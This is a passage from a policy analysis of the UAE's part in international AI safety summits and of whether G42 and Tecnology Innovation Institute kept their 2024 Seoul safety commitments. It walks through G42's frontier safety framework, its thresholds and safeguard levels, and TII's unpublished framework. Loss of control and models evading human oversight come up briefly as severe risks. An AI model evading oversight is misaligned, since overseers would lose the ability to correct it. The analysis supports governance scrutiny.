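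A more demanding text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), appeared on 9 November 2026, again in Paris. In it, governments and companies agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They singled out cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control. Developers committed to being able to shut down their models, even during training, and the parties agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results. Developers also acknowledged that people can strip the safeguards from models, but wanted to preserve the benefits of open release. This issue, which the Bletchley Declaration had avoided, directly concerns Falcon.

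The first nine governments to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. The UAE was not among them, and no Emirati developer was among the nine companies. Little can be concluded from this, because Germany, India and the United States were missing too, and it is not known whom France invited. Two weeks later Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had signed what he called the Paris Call for AI Security, which appears to be the same text. No full list has come to light, so the UAE may have joined in the meantime. Bahrain's signature shows that a Gulf state close to Washington could support language this strong.

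The UAE did attend the next meeting, a special summit on AI safety that Barbados and the United Nations held in Bridgetown on 23 November. Noura Al Kaabi, a minister of state, took part, according to Aletihad's *نورة الكعبي تشارك في قمة بريدجتاون الخاصة بسلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في بربادوس* (2026). Guterres called there for talks on a multilateral framework with common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. He wanted countries to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's Call to Action urged more investment in poorer countries' AI capacity, a cause the UAE already supports.

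Finland's government said the meeting had also heeded a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models from the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). It is unclear whether the UAE has backed that call or Guterres's framework.

The UAE's record looks much more like a habit of joining summit statements than a lasting commitment to safety. The UAE has not resisted strong language, and in Seoul it endorsed some of the most specific wording on severe risks that governments had yet agreed. But it was just as willing to endorse texts that omitted those risks, and there is no public sign that it pressed for the thresholds after other governments stopped mentioning them.

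Other small countries have done more than attend summits, even if they have little influence over what larger powers write. Finland and Norway issued a call of their own, and Barbados, which has no frontier developer and far less money than the UAE, co-hosted a summit on the subject. The UAE has more to bargain with than any of them, including capital, data centres and its own models.

### Geneva in 2027 and the UAE's summit in 2028

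The UAE will soon have more say over the summits. In New Delhi it announced that it would host the 2028 summit and co-chair the 2027 one with Switzerland. In the state news agency's account, published in Aletihad as *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026), Al Olama said the country's role was to build bridges between nations and develop joint policies for the responsible use of AI. He also wanted AI to be adopted faster. The article promises "safe, ethical, and inclusive" AI but does not mention frontier models or severe risks.

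How much influence the UAE will have in Geneva is unclear. The description of the UAE as "co-chair" comes from the Emirati side. Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, said his country looked forward to working with the UAE (Swissinfo), and BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reported that the UAE would be a partner for the meeting. The Swiss government has put its own environment and communications department in charge of the preparations. The main event will cost an estimated six million Swiss francs, and the government says sponsors will not influence the agenda.

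The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Parmelin had earlier said that the summit would focus on international law and on building commonly accepted rules, and that smaller nations should organise to keep a few big powers from controlling the technology. News from the autumn adds little about severe risks. During a visit to India in October, Parmelin backed equitable access to AI's benefits, research and knowledge (Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026)).

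No public agenda for the 2028 summit was known by early December 2026. The host's choice of agenda will matter, since Britain kept the first summit largely to frontier risks and France moved the third away from them. As host, the UAE could ask governments to finish the thresholds it agreed in Seoul to help develop.

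## What the UAE government, G42 and TII did about their promises

The UAE's credibility in asking things of other governments in 2028 will depend partly on what it has done at home. It has named people to international scientific panels and opened a laboratory that certifies AI systems, but it does not appear to have a public body that tests models for severe risks. Its two best-known developers, G42 and TII, both promised in 2024 to publish a safety framework, which sets out the risks a developer tests for, the level of risk it considers intolerable and what it does if that level is reached. G42 published its framework on time, but TII, which is part of government, apparently still has not published one.

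### Science, testing and law

At Bletchley Park every country agreed to nominate experts for Bengio's report, now called the *International AI Safety Report*. The UAE kept this promise, though it was a small one, because the expert advisory panel gives technical feedback and endorses no policy. The membership list for the UK government's report, updated in July 2025, names the UAE's nominee as Noora AlMalek, an associate project manager in the Emirati government's AI office. Canada and Britain chose scientific advisers to government, China and Brazil chose professors, and Australia and the Philippines had nobody in place at the time. It is hard to tell much from a job title about what someone contributed.

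In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed Tuka Alhanai, a computer engineer at New York University Abu Dhabi, to its new 40-member scientific panel on AI, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly Appoints Dr. Tuka Alhanai to Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). The ministry called her one of two representatives of the Arab region. Since the panel is supposed to be independent, her seat is better evidence of expertise in Abu Dhabi than of government policy.

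The UAE has done less about testing. It is not a member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which began in 2024 and has since changed its name. The British institute, AISI (2026), lists ten members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Most of them had planned the network together in Seoul, but Kenya was not in that group, so the UAE could probably have joined too if it had set up an institute and wanted to.

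Its nearest equivalent is the National AI Test and Validation Lab. The UAE's Cyber Security Council, the American networking company Cisco and the firm Open Innovation AI announced it on 4 May 2026 (Open Innovation AI, 2026). The lab will test and certify models, agents and applications for government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that deploy AI at scale, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first national lab to test and certify AI systems*. TahawulTech reports that the lab will certify them against the UAE's cybersecurity policies and global standards.

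This goes further than the 2024 policy position, which gave the council no role in examining models. But the lab serves organisations that use AI, and using the lab seems to be voluntary. A bank could find out whether a chatbot is secure enough to install, which suits Al Olama's use-based approach. TII could apparently release a new Falcon model without sending it to the lab first. It is also unclear whether the tests cover loss of control or help with biological weapons, and a cybersecurity agency would need to hire different experts to test for either.

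No Emirati law is known to require developers to test frontier models, and such a law would fit poorly with Al Olama's preference for gradual restriction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how some other jurisdictions have begun to legislate. California makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. The EU's AI law imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and these developers can show compliance by signing a code that requires such a framework. In the UAE, as far as is known, a developer that ignores its own safety promises faces no penalty.

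### How the two developers are tied to the state

TII is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute, WEF announce 'Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies'*. The council belongs to the emirate of Abu Dhabi, but the federal government endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The distinction probably matters less in practice than in law, because the ruler of Abu Dhabi is also the UAE's president.

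G42 has outside investors, including Microsoft, but its leadership has been very close to the state. When Microsoft invested in April 2024, G42's chairman was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president. It is unclear how much of the company the state owns.

Despite these ties, the promises that developers made in Seoul apply only to the organisations that made them. In the text, "home governments" are outsiders who may advise on thresholds and receive information too sensitive to publish. The UAE took on no duty when G42 and TII signed up, nor did the two developers when the UAE endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

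The ties affect what the government could do about a broken promise. Abu Dhabi could tell TII to write a safety framework, while France would have to pass a law or persuade Mistral AI to publish a framework.

### What the developers promised in Seoul

Sixteen developers, including G42 and TII, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the day before ministers agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Four more joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions up to February 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

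Under the main commitments, a developer assesses the severe risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them and gives examples. It then describes the safeguards that would keep the risk below those thresholds. It also commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can do this.

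The signatories also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive details, and to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Outsiders can check that last promise most easily, because it has a deadline and calls for a public document. They can rarely see whether a company tested a model during training.

When TII signed the commitments, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, called the institute a "firm believer" in trusted and secure AI and said it was committed to making its models open-source, according to The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024). The commitments allow open release, but testing before release matters more when a developer cannot recall the model afterwards.

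### G42's framework

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened. In its announcement, G42 (2025) presented the framework as part of its commitment to both the Seoul promises and the Bletchley Declaration. G42 had help from two non-profits, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI.

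The framework has two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could enable someone "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, or could help design new ones with much greater potential for damage. It crosses the second if it could automate powerful cyberattacks that could cause critical damage. Stelling and colleagues point out that neither threshold includes a number, so no particular test score obliges G42 to act.

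The announcement overstated what the thresholds cover. It said they also dealt with autonomous decision-making, but the summary on G42's website lists autonomous operation and manipulation only as possible additions. The framework has no threshold for chemical weapons or for models that evade human oversight, although the ministers in Seoul named both as severe risks. G42 evidently has some means of testing for chemical risks, because at the same time it launched a public leaderboard that compares models on cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

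Other developers have similar gaps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. Meta's framework also leaves out loss of control, while those of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon all include some form of autonomy or automated AI research.

G42 requires at least the second of four levels of safeguards for a model that crosses either threshold. It has one scale for deployment and another for protecting a model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run a copy of it.

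| Level | Safeguards on deployment | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic measures, such as a public summary of the model and a channel for reporting incidents | None; G42 may release the model openly |
| 2 | Filters on requests and answers, later review of stored conversations, release to trusted users first | Access limited by role and place, separate networks, simulated attacks |
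| 3 | Anomaly detection, adversarial testing with subject experts, phased release | Approval by several people, encryption, access only for verified users |
| 4 | To be defined | To be defined |

G42 is supposed to have these safeguards ready before a model reaches the threshold. If it cannot protect the weights well enough, it must pause further development of the model. If its deployment safeguards fall short, it must "restrict" deployment, which is weaker than the Seoul wording because it could still allow a limited release.

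The table also shows that G42 reconciles open release with its promises by considering it only for models with minimal dangerous capabilities. TII could adopt the same rule without giving up openness altogether.

Four G42 executives sit on the board that oversees all this: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. When G42 announced the board, the chief responsible AI officer, Andrew Jackson, was also chief executive of Inception, a G42 company that develops AI products. He therefore had a commercial interest in the decisions he was supposed to check.

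To address this kind of problem, G42's framework promised annual external audits and an annual public transparencyile report. G42 also promised internal test reports on its most advanced models at least every six months, and said it would share more detailed information with the UAE government, although it is unclear which public body would have the expertise to judge it. The first audit and transparency report should have come by early 2026, but it is unclear whether they did.

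As written, G42's framework compares well with others. METR examined twelve frameworks, and G42's is one of six that contain all nine elements it looked for, including conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) and above the median of 18%. It did best on governance, where it came second, largely because it had promised external audits and a management committee on risk. It scored zero for oversight by its board of directors.

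The ranking calls for some caution because SaferAI had helped write the document it was assessing, as the study discloses, and because the scores measure companies' promises. A company that promises an audit gets credit whether or not the audit takes place.

G42 does not seem to have revised the framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list archived in December 2025, records updates by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI but none by G42. In May 2026 G42 still offered the framework on its website, apparently unchanged. It had promised an external review every year. A review could leave the text unchanged, but AI models improved a great deal in that time, and the framework still listed thresholds for autonomy and manipulation only as possibilities.

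### How a new model would go through G42's tests

It is unclear to what extent any released Falcon or G42 model has been tested for dangerous capabilities. The passages that Stelling and colleagues quote from the framework do show what should happen if, for example, G42 finished a new Arabic-language model.

G42 would first compare its model with other developers' models on relevant public benchmarks. If its model did worse than one already known to be "definitively below" the threshold, G42 would presume that its own was also below the threshold. G42 could then stop without running dedicated tests for biological or cyber risks.

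If the comparison did not settle the matter, G42 would run preliminary tests, such as standard sets of biology questions and exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. The framework does not specify what score would be worrying. If the results could not rule out a dangerous level of skill, G42 would test in more depth. Its staff would try to draw out the model's full abilities with better prompts, extra training and software tools, and might test it in Arabic. They would compare its answers about biological weapons with those of experts. In a more ambitious test, they could check whether people do better at safe laboratory work with the model's help. For cyber risks, they would have the model attack protected targets in a closed environment.

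If the model crossed the threshold, G42 would have to apply the second level of safeguards and add a higher threshold to the framework. G42 could not release the model openly, because the second level requires the company to keep the weights from malicious outsiders.

The initial comparison makes sense for a developer behind the frontier, because in-depth tests are expensive and a model that is clearly worse at biology than a harmless one is unlikely to be dangerous. But it becomes less useful as AI improves. Once the leading models approach or cross the thresholds, G42 can no longer use them for comparison and has to find an older or weaker model that someone has shown to be safe. A new G42 model would have to be worse than that one to skip the in-depth tests, and a company trying to compete is unlikely to build many such models.

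The shortcut also depends on the choice of benchmarks. G42 has planned to test models trained on biological and chemical data, and such a model could be poor at general tasks but dangerously good at designing toxins.

### TII's missing framework

In December 2025, METR listed TII among six signatories that had not published a framework. The others were Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Chinese developers 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI. Stelling and colleagues name the same six. Web searches on 6 December 2026 found no framework from TII, 22 months after the deadline.

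TII is therefore one of a varied group of signatories that includes the leading AI developer in France, the host of the Paris summit. Two more signatories, IBM and Samsung, published related documents, but METR does not count either among the twelve frameworks.

TII may well test its models for dangerous capabilities, and it may report results alongside some releases. Neither would replace a framework, because test results describe a single model and usually come after the developer has decided to release it. In a framework, the developer commits in advance to stopping a release if tests show certain results, so outsiders can tell if it later weakens that standard.

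### Whether the promise covers models below the frontier

TII could argue that it is not obliged to produce a framework because it does not build frontier models. The text of the commitments gives this some support, because the closing paragraph limits all references to AI models to "frontier AI models or systems only" and, like the Bletchley Declaration, defines frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models. On that reading, a developer whose models are less capable than the most advanced ones would not have to assess them or set thresholds.

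The promise to publish, however, applies to all of "the above organisations", a list that includes TII by name. They undertake to publish a framework by the Paris summit, with no exemption for those whose models have fallen behind. Because the framework is supposed to demonstrate responsible development of frontier models, the promise could be read as not applying to a developer that has none. That reading is possible but strained, because it would let a developer take credit for the promise in May 2024 and then decide privately that it had never applied.

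The commitments also allow signatories to change their approach as the science develops, if they publicly explain why. If TII believes Falcon is outside their scope, it could use that provision to say so. No such explanation is known.

Two other signatories, Canada's Cohere and South Korea's Naver, published frameworks even though neither is usually counted among the leading AI developers. G42 wrote a rule specifically for models weaker than other developers', and METR offers a sample framework for "pre-frontier" AI.

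The defence is more persuasive about risk than about duty. A weaker model is less likely to help anyone build a weapon, and if stronger open models are already available, another Falcon may add very little danger. But the best models keep improving, and a model that can help a novice make a pathogen is dangerous however far it trails them. A model well behind the best of 2026 may be better than the best of 2024, which were the models governments were considering in Seoul. TII would have to test Falcon, or at least compare it with models that others have tested, to know whether it has such dangerous abilities.

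On the ordinary reading, TII has broken its promise to publish, although this has probably added little danger so far. It could still keep the promise late, with little effort. For now, it would be enough to publish a few pages on which risks it checks before a release, which stronger models it compares Falcon with, and what result would make it withhold a model.
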